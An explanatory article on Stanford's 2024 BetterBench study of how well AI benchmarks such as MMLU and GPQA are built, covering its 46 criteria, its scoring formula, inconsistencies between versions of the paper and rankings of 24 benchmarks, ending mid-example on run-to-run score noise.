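# BetterBench: Stanford's 2024 assessment of how well AI benchmarks are built

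## AI benchmarks and their critics before BetterBench

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a metric that turns a system's results into a score. Researchers share benchmarks so that they can compare systems. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 widely used benchmarks against 46 criteria of good construction and found large differences in quality. Its six authors, five of them at Stanford University, published the study at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. By then, companies and governments were relying on benchmark scores for purposes well beyond research, and complaints about the tests had been growing for several years.

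### How a benchmark works

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word "benchmark" to land surveying, where a groove in a surface was the fixed reference point for measuring heights. In AI, the reference point is usually a set of questions with known answers.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a typical benchmark. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents its 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. One high school mathematics question is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the right answer is 76 because the list includes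 both ends.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by giving it each question after up to five solved examples and ending the text with the word "Answer". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The researchers took the most probable of the four answer letters as the model's answer and reported the percentage it got right. Random guessing yields 25%. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%, and crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%, using the scores of people at the 95th percentile of the underlying exams where they had them and educated guesses where they didn't.

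GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A Benchmark, came out in November 2023 and is a good deal harder. According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024), its "Diamond" subset consists of questions on which experts in the field agreed, while experts from other fields failed despite spending more than half an hour on each with full internet access. Graduate-level experts in the right field score between 60% and 80%. (In BetterBench, MMLU came last of the 24 benchmarks and GPQA did much better.)

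Criticism of benchmarks relies on a few technical terms. Reproducibility is whether others can rerun a benchmark and get the published results. If the makers of MMLU had released the questions but not the wording around them, a second team would have had to guess that wording and might have gotten a different score. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could correctly list the order of operations in arithmetic but still completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. A question about the rule would therefore have measured recall rather than the ability to calculate.

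Contamination occurs when a benchmark's test items appear in a model's training data. If that data included a web page with the question about the list from 25 to 100 and its answer, the model could pick B without counting. Saturation occurs when leading models score near the maximum, so the benchmark no longer separates them. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, saturated quickly, with top models passing the human score within a year.

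### What people did with the scores by 2024

Companies quoted benchmark results when they launched models. Google's *Gemini* (December 2023), a technical report on a new family of models, presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU, with a score above 90%. Google's chief executive gave the figure as 90.0%. The Markup cited his claim in *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), an article about experts who considered such tests close to meaningless.

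The claim was weaker than it sounded. Gemini Ultra beat the human-expert level by only a fraction of a point, and Hendrycks and colleagues had partly guessed that level, 89.8%. The score also depended on how Google prompted the model. In a comparison table that Anthropic published three months later, drawing on Google's own reports, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% on MMLU in the plain format with five solved examples.

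Anthropic's table, published with the launch of Claude 3 in March 2024, listed the largest model, Opus, at 86.8% on MMLU and OpenAI's GPT-4 at 86.4%. If one treats MMLU's 14,079 test questions as a random sample, each score has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a lead of that size. Anthropic was more careful with GPQA. Results varied a great deal from run to run, so it averaged ten runs, shuffling the order of the answer options each time, and reported 50.4% for Opus on the Diamond questions.

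Reuel and colleagues write that the documents introducing GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini reported results on both MMLU and GPQA without acknowledging the difference in quality between them. This is true of all three only for MMLU. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, eight months before GPQA existed, and Anthropic's table takes GPT-4's GPQA result from the GPQA paper and lists none for Gemini.

Governments had begun to build on the same tests. On 10 May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, released Inspect, a free software library for testing models' abilities and scoring the results. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024) names start-ups, academics, AI developers and other governments as the intended users. Inspect included both MMLU and GPQA, which Reuel and colleagues thought could lead to misleading evaluations.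 Later that year the institute added a public collection of ready-made tests. In *Announcing Inspect Evals*, Allaire mentioned the lack of shared standards of measurement as a problem for everyone who runs evaluations. He also wrote that the collection contained most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly report, so the public toolkit largely adopted the developers' own choice of tests.

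The EU AI Act uses benchmarks, but more narrowly than BetterBench implies. BetterBench cites Article 51 of the Act in passing, as an example of policy that supports third-party evaluation of models. The article is a classification rule that sets out when a general-purpose AI model counts as one "with systemic risk", a status that brings extra obligations for its developer. According to the official text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The law presumes such capabilities once the computation used in training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model by decision, and is responsible for supplementing the benchmarks as technology changes.

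Article 51 does not list benchmarks, set a pass mark or provide for third-party testing, and its only requirement on quality is the word "appropriate". A benchmark result can therefore help determine a model's legal status, even though it has not been settled which benchmarks are good enough for that purpose. Eriksson and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre note that benchmarks also feature in several other parts of the Act, including the accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

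### The earlier critics

Eriksson and colleagues gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the shortcomings of benchmarks. More than half date from 2023 or later. Raji, Denton and colleagues objected to the way researchers generalise from scores in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). Their paper supplied much of the vocabulary for this criticism, including the definition of a benchmark that Reuel and colleagues adopted. Its title alludes to a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world.

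Raji and colleagues argue that a few influential benchmarks, such as ImageNet for recognising objects in photographs and GLUE for language, had come to stand for general abilities like vision or language understanding. But every benchmark is a finite collection that particular people drew from particular sources. A high score is evidence of performance on that collection, and claiming a general ability requires further evidence. They treat this problem as a failure of construct validity, which better code or a larger dataset would not fix.

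MMLU is open to the same objection, since Hendrycks and colleagues offered it as a way of evaluating "the breadth and depth of a model's academic and professional understanding". A narrow test still seems useful for ranking models against each other, and Reuel and colleagues similarly say that most benchmarks give a relative signal, not an absolute one. But this does not justify a launch claim like "human-expert performance", which is absolute. Others have since studied validity on a much larger scale, notably Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what matters*.

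A year after the paper by Raji and colleagues, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) studied saturation in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*. They collected data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, a public repository of results. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more points in time, so many were never widely used. For 654 benchmarks with a long enough record, the researchers sorted 1,079 curves of the best result over time by shape. Of these, 460 rose steadily, 378 came close to their ceiling early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat for a while before jumping.

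A curve can also flatten because a technique has reached its limits or researchers have lost interest in a test, and the 378 curves mix these cases with saturation. Still, Ott and colleagues concluded that a large fraction of benchmarks had quickly moved towards saturation. They explained that if people keep using such a benchmark, differences between models become too small to tell from chance, and the remaining gains come increasingly from tuning to quirks of the test that do not carry over to other data.

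By 2024 attention had moved to the tests made for large language models. McIntosh, Susnjak and colleagues (2024), in *Inadequacies of Large Language Model Benchmarks*, reviewed 23 of them, MMLU included. They drew up a list of possible faults under the headings of people, process and technology, a scheme they borrowed from cybersecurity, and recorded for each benchmark whether the fault was present and whether its makers had acknowledged or fixed it. By their count 22 of the 23 failed to deal with the way a model's answers vary with the format of a test. They cite evidence that a change as trivial as writing [A] instead of (A) before an answer option can shift accuracy by about 5%. They also counted 22 benchmarks that could not distinguish genuine reasoning from optimisation for the test. Only 6 of the 23 had been through peer review. (The critique itself reached a journal in January 2026,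 according to the reference list of *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026).)

These counts rest on the reviewers' reading of each benchmark and on published opinion, not on new experiments. They are also more informative about the field than about any one test, because a fault shared by 22 of 23 benchmarks does not help anyone choose among those 22. McIntosh and colleagues wrote that they did not aim to elevate any specific benchmark.

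### Lessons from other fields

Other disciplines had debated benchmarks for longer. Reuel and colleagues drew four lessons from work in fields including transistor hardware, environmental quality and bioinformatics, where researchers compare programs that analyse biological data.

One piece of advice is to design benchmarks for downstream utility, meaning that the tasks should resemble what people will eventually use the system for. Peter Chapman, writing about environmental quality in 2018, thought the best benchmarks were specific to a situation. Work on comparing protein sequences adds that a method should be tested with only the information it would have in real use. General exams like MMLU fit this advice badly, because few people need a model to answer exam questions in 57 subjects.

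BetterBench draws on psychology and educational testing for its treatment of validity. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out how to collect and interpret evidence for a test of an attribute that has no adequate outside criterion, such as a personality trait. "Reasoning" in a language model is arguably such an attribute. The more mechanical safeguards come from bioinformatics: a test set large enough for differences to reach statistical significance, updates that prevent developers from tailoring their methods to the test, and an answer key produced without the methods under evaluation.

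Scores should also be interpretable by non-specialists, who most need help choosing between many tools. BetterBench therefore calls for stating a benchmark's purpose and scope and for disclosing the details of the procedure, which researchers who compare transistors have also urged. Chapman went further, arguing that a benchmark should never be the basis of a final decision and that a misleading benchmark is the worst case. Article 51 comes fairly close to the use Chapman warned against, although it also allows other inputs.

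The remaining lesson, accessibility, is the least controversial. A good benchmark is easy to obtain and run, and if it runs on a computer, its data and scripts have to be available or nobody can reproduce the results. Accessibility is also the easiest of the four lessons for an outsider to check, since they only have to see whether the files are available. Validity is the hardest to check and takes an expert in the subject to judge.

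### The gap

Little of this advice had reached AI in a form that benchmark makers or users could apply. Critics had mostly described what was wrong with AI benchmarks. Guidelines existed for datasets, such as data cards (a standard form of documentation) and the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. But a benchmark also includes evaluation code and a scoring method, which those guidelines do not cover.

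Reuel and colleagues therefore said that nobody had published a structured assessment of the quality of AI benchmarks, or used one to compare widely used benchmarks. Someone choosing between MMLU and GPQA in early 2024, for example, had no published grade for either. The assessment and comparison were to cover tests for foundation models (FMs), which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, like GPT-4, and tests for non-FM systems, such as a program that only classifies medical images. The claim to be first depends partly on that breadth. McIntosh and colleagues had already checked 23 benchmarks against a common list of faults, but they covered only language model benchmarks and produced a catalogue of shared weaknesses.

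## How the 46 criteria were chosen and scored

BetterBench grew out of Anka Reuel's frustration with trying to get existing benchmarks to run for other research, according to Tech Brew (2025). Reuel, a PhD student in computer science at Stanford, told the outlet that benchmark design was "kind of like the Wild West". The study's criteria reflect that experience, since 32 of the 46 concern code, documentation and upkeep.

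Reuel and Amelia Hardy, a researcher in Stanford's natural language processing group, contributed equally. *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief on the study, also gives the posts of the other four. Max Lamparth was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, Malcolm Hardy a researcher at the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, and Mykel Kochenderfer an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics. The paper lists Chandler Smith under Northeastern University, while the brief lists Smith as a research scholar at ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, an AI safety training programme. The six posted the paper online on 20 November 2024. Reuel and colleagues presented it in Vancouver on 12 December as a NeurIPS "spotlight", a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers.

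### From interviews to criteria

The authors started by reviewing the literature on benchmarking in AI and in the other fields they drew lessons from. They identified five stakeholder groups: benchmark developers, model developers, model users, AI researchers, and regulators together with standard-setting bodies. They then held unstructured interviews with more than 20 unpaid volunteers drawn from all five groups.

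BetterBench used these conversations to define five stages in a benchmark's life cycle (design, implementation, documentation, maintenance and retirement) and to identify what each group wanted from a benchmark across those stages. A company choosing a model for customer service, for instance, might want to know which of two related benchmarks deserves more weight.

Reuel and colleagues turned these wishes into candidate criteria. They scored a criterion only if a benchmark's developer controls it and if they and their interviewees agreed that a good benchmark should meet it. This excluded some important questions, such as whether a test should be broad or specific and whether its questions should be fixed or change over time, because the answers depend on the test's purpose. It also excluded resistance to gaming, which is hard for an outsider to verify. They left out the advice that a benchmark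 should reliably detect an improvement of 1% and discussed it separately as a design consideration. They listed saturation, construct validity and the lack of any standard for reporting results as open challenges that developers cannot fully solve alone.

The filter made scoring feasible, but it favoured practices that are easy to check and hard to object to. The evidence of agreement is also fairly weak. The authors showed every interviewee their criteria during the interview and asked for feedback, so interviewees were partly reacting to an existing list. BetterBench reports a "normative consensus" without a tally of who agreed with which criteria.

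To calibrate the scoring, three of the authors independently graded the same benchmark and rewrote the guidelines wherever they had interpreted a criterion differently. They showed the revised guidelines to members of all five groups, then revised them again. A flow diagram in the paper shows that after scoring had begun, the authors analysed results, added or reworded criteria, and rescored benchmarks they had already graded. This is a normal way to develop a rubric, but it means that the 24 benchmarks helped shape the criteria, so their scores are not an independent test of them.

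The final set contained 16 foundation model benchmarks and 8 others, with priority given to those on which model developers had recently reported results. The reviewers worked by hand because the information was scattered across papers, websites and code repositories on GitHub. They considered only what a benchmark's own developers had released. For example, the UK institute's Inspect library lets anyone run MMLU with maintained code, but that would not raise MMLU's score.

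At least two authors reviewed each benchmark independently and then had to agree on the final scores. A third could settle a deadlock, but none occurred. The paper does not report how often the reviewers agreed before discussing their scores. That figure would have been more informative than the lack of deadlocks, because consensus between co-authors does not show that two strangers using the same rubric would give the same score.

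### The stages and their criteria

A benchmark earns 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partially meeting it, 5 for mentioning the issue without resolving it, and 0 for doing none of these. Reviewers can also mark a criterion "not applicable", which removes it from the average.

The 14 design criteria cover purpose and interpretation. Developers should define the ability they are testing, explain how the tasks capture it, and describe how people should and shouldn't use the scores. They should report scores for humans and for random guessing. They should also test several wordings of the same input, which would address the sensitivity to format that McIntosh and colleagues had criticised. One criterion is that developers specify use cases and types of user. The paper's example of good practice is a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Its use case is an adult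 chatting in English with a general-purpose assistant in Western Europe or North America, and its user types are a typical user, a malicious one and one at risk of harm.

Some design points are much easier to earn than others. A benchmark gets full marks for involving experts if one co-author has a professional or academic background in the subject. It gets 10 if the team consulted outside experts but didn't explain how their advice changed the design.

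Implementation has 11 criteria, most of them about whether other people can run the test. The evaluation code and data should be accessible, and the code should work both with models that users reach over the internet and with models on their own machines. Several criteria deal with contamination. Developers can put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, into every public file of test data. A company that filters its training data for the string can then remove the test, and a model that has learned the string gives away that its training data included those files. Developers can also add a task that checks whether a model has trained on the benchmark, and publish rules that forbid such training. (The reviewers checked only that rules existed, not whether anyone could enforce them.)

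By the count used here, 18 criteria concern documentation. They range from comments in the code to a discussion of the benchmark's limitations. For example, a benchmark of politeness should state whose norms it applies, because politeness varies between cultures. Other criteria cover the licence, peer review, data sources and how people labelled the data.

Maintenance has only three criteria: a check within the past year that the code still works, a maintained feedback channel, and a contact person. Retirement has none, because the authors reasoned that they could not assess the retirement of benchmarks still in use or predict what the developers would eventually do. Their advice for this stage includes archiving the data and clearly marking the benchmark as retired. One design criterion is also relevant to retirement, since knowing the highest possible score helps developers see when a benchmark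 is saturated.

### Two rubrics in full

The paper's appendix sets out what earns 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion. The table gives these levels for two criteria, the script that replicates a benchmark's first published results and the feedback channel.

| Points | Script to replicate results | Maintained feedback channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developers provide no script | The developers have not responded to GitHub issues more than three months old |
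| 5 | The paper mentions replicability but does not address it | The developers point users to GitHub issues for feedback, but have left some unanswered for more than three months |
| 10 | A script reproduces some of the paper's results | The developers acknowledge every issue within three months but do not resolve or close all of them |
| 15 | A script reproduces all of the paper's results | The developers acknowledge and address every issue within three months, or state that they will not act on it; or there are no open issues |

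The replication rubric is good because its levels follow a natural order and a reviewer can look for the script and compare it with the paper. The top level of the feedback rubric is flawed because a benchmark that nobody uses will have no open issues and so earns full marks. A popular benchmark with hundreds of user questions can get 5 or less because of one old unanswered message. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an empty issue list may mean either that the benchmark works well or that few people use it. They preferred an imperfect proxy to leaving the criterion out, and they call the three-month limit arbitrary.

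The check on code has a similar weakness. A benchmark can score 0 if its developers haven't touched the main files for a year, even if the code runs perfectly. It scores 15 if the repository's README has a dated sentence saying that the developers have checked the code.

### From points to scores

For each stage, the authors averaged a benchmark's points over the applicable criteria. The design average is the design score. The usability score combines the other three stages:

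S = (n_I × s_I + n_D × s_D + n_M × s_M) / (n_I + n_D + n_M)

Here s_I, s_D and s_M are the average points for implementation, documentation and maintenance, and each n is the number of applicable criteria in that stage. The formula gives the plain mean of the points across all applicable criteria in these stages.

The study's averages across the 24 benchmarks illustrate how the usability score works. They are 6.2 for implementation, 10.1 for documentation and 9.6 for maintenance (two of them differ by 0.1 in the conference version). If all 32 criteria apply, the calculation is (11 × 6.2 + 18 × 10.1 + 3 × 9.6) / 32 = 278.8 / 32, or about 8.7. This matches the paper's average usability score, though the two need not match exactly because the number of applicable criteria varies between benchmarks.

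Stages with more criteria therefore count for more. Documentation supplies 18 of the 32 usability criteria and maintenance only 3. When all the criteria apply, a benchmark whose developers have completely abandoned it loses at most 3 × 15 / 32, or 1.4 points, so with full marks elsewhere it would still score 13.6. This is in tension with the paper's statement that even an optimally built benchmark "will cease to be useful if it is not maintained".

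Reuel and colleagues consider a benchmark "reasonably good" if its mean score is 10 or more, because partly meeting a criterion earns 10 points. A benchmark can reach that mean even if it scores below 10 on some criteria. For example, scores of 15, 15 and 0 on three maintenance criteria average 10. The label "partial" is also generous in places. A benchmark that names the ability it tests without defining it still gets 10 points for definition.

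The 0/5/10/15 scale is no more granular than 0/1/2/3, although the authors also defend it on that ground. Both scales have four levels, and multiplying every score by five leaves the rankings unchanged. Both also give the step from no mention to a passing mention the same weight as the step from partial to full compliance.

### The limits the authors concede

The paper acknowledges most of its weaknesses. The first it lists is that it weights criteria equally, even though they differ in how much effort they take and how much they contribute to quality. In the appendix, the authors justify the criterion on access to test data by saying that without such access "a benchmark cannot be used". Yet a benchmark that fails only this criterion loses 15/32 of a point and gets a usability score of 14.5, the same as one that fails only the criterion on code comments.

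The four-level scale is also coarse, since a benchmark that barely meets a criterion gets the same score of 10 as one that almost fully meets it. The authors accept this because clear-cut categories make scoring relatively objective, which is a reasonable choice for a rubric that reviewers apply by hand. However, they did not publish how often reviewers agreed, which makes it harder to judge how objective the scoring was.

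Equal weights let developers game the score by picking the easy criteria. A developer could easily add a dated note that the code works, a contact address, a licence, a statement about harmful content, a set of rules for users, and a canary string in the files. Together these six additions could raise a usability score by 6 × 15 / 32, or 2.8 points, without improving any test question. The authors reply that a benchmark that meets only the easy criteria is still better than one that meets none. They also ask developers not to game the assessment, for instance by updating the date of a code check they did not run.

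A licence or a contact address does help users, so their reply works for a checklist. It works less well for a ranking, where easy points can lift one benchmark above another that is better in ways that took more effort. The paper encourages such comparisons by suggesting that model users could prioritise the higher-scoring of two related benchmarks, and that regulators could accept only benchmarks above a certain score as proof of compliance. It also cautions that the assessment offers only "minimum quality assurances" and cannot determine whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

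The largest omission is construct validity, which BetterBench leaves out of scope because judging it would take in-depth analysis by experts in each field. Some design criteria come close to the subject, but they only reward benchmarks for giving an explanation. A benchmark earns 15 points for describing how the tested ability translates into every task, whether or not the description is convincing. The appendix justifies this by saying that a clear explanation "ensures" that the tasks reflect the intended abilities. That is too strong, because an explanation lets a reader examine the link between ability and task, and the link may turn out to be poor.

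BetterBench states that its framework covers only public benchmarks, and that researchers with fewer resources and connections may find requirements such as expert involvement harder to meet.

### Why the counts differ

BetterBench has 46 criteria, but a reader who adds them up may get a different number, mainly because the criterion on reporting statistical significance is not always in the same category. The main text lists it under implementation, the appendix with the full rubrics lists it under documentation, and the policy brief appears to count it in both.

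| Stage | Main text | Appendix rubrics | Printed checklist | Policy brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Implementation | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Documentation | 18 | 19 | 12 | 19 |
| Maintenance | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 46 | 46 | 40 | 47 |

The choice of stage doesn't affect a benchmark's usability score, which pools the criteria, but it does change the stage averages. If the criteria are split as in the appendix, the study's stage averages would give a usability score of about 8.8 instead of the published 8.7. This suggests that BetterBench calculated the averages with the criterion under implementation, though criteria marked "not applicable" make the comparison inexact.

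The paper includes a checklist for developers to check their own work. It contains 40 items and omits six criteria on data documentation: a persistent identifier, standardised metadata, data cleaning steps, the labelling process, how representative the data is, and a standard documentation format such as data cards. The policy brief nevertheless describes a checklist of 46 practices.

An older version of the study probably explains this. The BetterBench abstract on the NeurIPS proceedings page still gives 40 best practices and 25 benchmarks, and the paper's flow diagram also shows 25 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues seem to have added the six data criteria and dropped a benchmark after writing that abstract, without updating every part of the paper. This doesn't affect the scores, but a developer who follows only the printed checklist would miss six criteria that count towards the usability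 score.

The BetterBench website is meant to keep the assessments current. Developers who want their benchmark in its database must submit the checklist with about one sentence of justification per item, including page numbers. The database gives a breakdown and explanation of each benchmark's score by criterion, and anyone who disagrees with a grade can request a re-assessment through the site.

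### How BetterBench graded itself

Reuel and colleagues regard BetterBench as a benchmark for benchmarks, so they filled in the 40-item checklist for their own work. They answered "yes" to 28 items and "not applicable" to the other 12.

Many of the exemptions make sense. BetterBench doesn't test AI models, so it doesn't need to support access to them over the internet or detect contaminated training data. Others are harder to accept. For example, the authors marked the script to replicate results "not applicable" and explained that they would release the code on publication. But the study has results to replicate, including averages and correlations, and the rubric doesn't exempt scripts that haven't been released yet. Its wording suggests that a promise to release the script should score 5 points.

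BetterBench also marked its own peer review "not applicable" because the paper was under submission, although the rubric awards exactly 5 points in that case. It exempted itself from automatic evaluation because all the grading was done by hand, which the rubric scores as 0. Some of its "yes" answers were also promises. For example, it justified a "yes" for build status, an indicator that the latest version of the code runs, by saying that a later release would include one.

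These choices matter because exempting a low-scoring item raises the average. BetterBench gives itself a "yes" on four implementation items and exempts itself from the other seven. If each "yes" is worth 15 points, its implementation score is a perfect 15. Scoring the missing script as 5 instead of exempting it would lower that score to 13.

The self-assessment also skips the six criteria missing from the checklist. To get full marks on one of them, which covers the labelling process, developers must report how well their annotators agreed. BetterBench's scores are also labels assigned by human reviewers, but the paper does not report how well those reviewers agreed.

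## What the scores of 24 benchmarks showed, November 2024

The 24 benchmarks did fairly well on design and documentation but badly on implementation, which averaged 6.2 points out of 15, below the 10 that Reuel and colleagues consider reasonably good. Benchmark teams tended to explain their tests but leave out much of the code and many of the safeguards that other people need to run them.

| Benchmarks | Design | Implementation | Documentation | Maintenance |
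|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 10.8 | 6.2 | 10.1 | 9.6 |
| 16 FM | 10.6 | 5.5 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| 8 non-FM | 11.2 | 7.5 | 9.9 | 10.6 |

These averages come from the version of the paper that Reuel and colleagues posted online in November 2024, although its text gives 10.7 for design instead of 10.8. In the NeurIPS proceedings, they report 10.7 for design, 6.1 for implementation and 9.7 for maintenance. The online version is probably the later one, because the proceedings file still has the line numbers and "Do not distribute" notice of a submitted draft. The two versions differ by at most 0.2 points in any stage average.

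BetterBench reports that implementation was the weakest stage for both groups, followed by maintenance, but maintenance was second weakest only among the FM benchmarks. Among the others, documentation (9.9) scored lower than maintenance (10.6).

Non-FM benchmarks look slightly more usable. If all criteria apply, the stage averages give them a usability score of about 9.1, against 8.5 for FM benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues tested such differences with bootstrap resampling, which recalculates the gap for many random samples drawn from the existing scores. They found no statistically significant difference between the groups in design or usability. The BetterBench website nevertheless claims "statistically significant quality differences within and across both categories". The paper's result is the one to trust, though with only eight non-FM benchmarks, the test could have detected only a large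 gap.

### How each benchmark ranked

The conference version plots the 24 benchmarks in order of their scores at each stage. The table below lists the ranks from those plots, with 1 as the best.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Design | Implementation | Documentation | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FM benchmarks** | | | | | |
| MLCommons AI Safety v0.5 | Safety of chat assistants | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
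| HumanEval | Writing code | 4 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| AgentBench | Language models acting as agents | 5 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| DecodingTrust | Trustworthiness of GPT models | 6 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Machiavelli | Trade-offs between reward and ethics | 7 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answering questions | 9 | 21 | 14 | 10 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 11 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| BIG-bench | A broad collection of language tasks | 13 | 7 | 8 | 16 |
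| MMMU | Questions combining text and images | 14 | 23 | 22 | 6 |
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common human falsehoods | 15 | 11 | 1 | 22 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 16 | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| BOLD | Bias in generated text | 18 | 24 | 20 | 21 |
| ARC Challenge | School science questions | 21 | 22 | 12 | 14 |
| GSM8k | Maths word problems | 22 | 14 | 17 | 23 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a passage continues | 23 | 19 | 21 | 15 |
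| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 24 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| **Non-FM benchmarks** | | | | | |
| ALE | Playing Atari games | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| SafeBench | Safety of self-driving vehicles | 3 | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| RL Unplugged | Learning to act from recorded data | 8 | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| PDEBench | Simulating physical systems | 10 | 9 | 4 | 11 |
| MedMNIST v2 | Classifying medical images | 12 | 17 | 19 | 7 |
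| FinRL-Meta | Trading in financial markets | 17 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Wordcraft | Common sense in game-playing agents | 19 | 12 | 23 | 12 |
| Procgen | Playing randomly generated games | 20 | 3 | 18 | 17 |

Small differences in rank mean little, especially for maintenance. That category has three criteria with four possible scores each, so only ten different averages are possible. Many of the 24 benchmarks must therefore be tied, and the plots list tied benchmarks in arbitrary order. MMLU, listed last for maintenance, and ALE, listed first, may each be tied with other benchmarks.

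ALE (the Arcade Learning Environment), released in 2013, is the oldest of the 24 benchmarks. It came first in implementation and maintenance and second in design, so age alone doesn't explain other benchmarks' low scores. The top three in implementation, ALE, FinRL-Meta and Procgen, are all simulated environments in which a program acts and receives rewards. These benchmarks are software, which may have led their developers to take more care over code than a team releasing a file of questions.

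MLCommons AI Safety v0.5 came first in design, but it had an advantage because BetterBench's rubric on use cases and types of user quotes it as the example. The rubric's top level requires the elements in that example, such as the cultural and geographic context. The paper also cites the benchmark in support of involving experts and drawing on literature from the field. Full marks on a single design criterion are worth only 15/14 (about 1.1) points, so this advantage can't explain a high design score, though it could decide first place.

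The criterion on rules for users also quotes v0.5, and it counts towards implementation, where v0.5 came fourth. Similarly, the criterion on detecting whether a model has trained on the test quotes the BIG-bench paper. A few benchmarks were therefore graded partly against their own practices, though it is sensible to borrow criteria from existing good practice.

### MMLU and GPQA

MMLU scored 5.5 and GPQA 11.0. Both are multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge, and companies often report them side by side, so this comparison is the most likely to matter to someone reading a launch announcement.

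The paper calls these figures weighted averages, while the policy brief gives usability scores of 5.0 for MMLU and 10.9 for GPQA. Both pairs could be correct if the paper's figures average all 46 criteria and the brief's average only the 32 usability criteria. MMLU's design score would then be about (46 × 5.5 − 32 × 5.0) / 14 = 6.6, and GPQA's about 11.2, which would fit their places in the design ranking. This is an inference, and the brief may instead contain revised numbers, since the paper elsewhere uses "weighted average" for the usability score.

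GPQA ranked 13 places above MMLU in design, 12 in implementation, 21 in documentation and 16 in maintenance. Documentation probably contributed most to the difference in usability, because it had the largest gap in rank and supplies 18 of the 32 usability criteria. Four benchmarks did worse than MMLU in implementation: BBQ, ARC Challenge, MMMU and BOLD.

MMLU's design score was low even though its makers earned points for reporting how well people and random guessing do on the test. The benchmark must have lost many points on the other 12 design criteria. GPQA ranked 11th for design, close to the middle.

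BetterBench compared how well each team built and documented its benchmark. The comparison isn't evidence that GPQA's questions measure scientific reasoning better than MMLU's measure knowledge. But poor construction causes practical problems, as with MMLU. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang (2024) wrote that model creators often produced their MMLU scores in inconsistent or problematic ways, which made the scores hard to compare. In response, they tested many models with the same simple prompts and published a leaderboard with every prompt and answer.

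### Results that others cannot easily replicate

Three of the 24 benchmarks had an easy-to-run script that replicated all the results in their original paper, four had one that replicated some of them, and 17 had none. The average score on this criterion was 3.75 out of 15, or 90 points in total. The complete and partial scripts account for 85 of those points, so the other five probably went to one of the 17 whose paper mentioned replication without providing a script.

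A replication script includes the evaluation code along with the inputs, outputs and settings that the developers used for their own results. Suppose a team runs a benchmark on its new model and gets 62%, while the original paper reports 68% for an older model. The new model may be worse, or the team may have formatted the questions differently. With a replication script, the team could find out which by first checking that it gets 68% for the older model, then changing only the model.

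Differences in set-up don't always change the result much. The research group Epoch AI compared how several software libraries run GPQA and found that they word the prompt differently and have different default temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is), with one using 0.5 and another 1.0. Yet the scores that developers reported on GPQA's Diamond subset matched those from independent runs. A missing script is therefore a reason for caution about a benchmark's published results, but it doesn't always mean they are wrong.

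Only 3 of the 24 benchmarks had a build status for their code, a practice that Reuel and colleagues say was relatively unknown among benchmark developers. Only a few, such as GPQA and BIG-bench, protected their test data with a canary string or encryption. Almost none included standardised metadata, a machine-readable description of the dataset.

### Noise in the scores

Fourteen of the 24 benchmarks had no repeated runs of the same model and no measure of uncertainty. The 24 benchmarks averaged 5.62 points on the statistical significance criterion, or about 135 points in total. If those 14 all scored 0, the other ten averaged 13.5, which suggests that developers who dealt with noise at all did so fairly thoroughly.

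A language model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, because it usually picks its words partly at random. Take two invented models, A and B, and run each five times on the same benchmark:

| Run | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 | 73 | 71 |
| 3 | 71 | 73 |
| 4 | 72 | 70 |
| 5 | 71 | 72 |
| Average | 71.4 | 71.6 |

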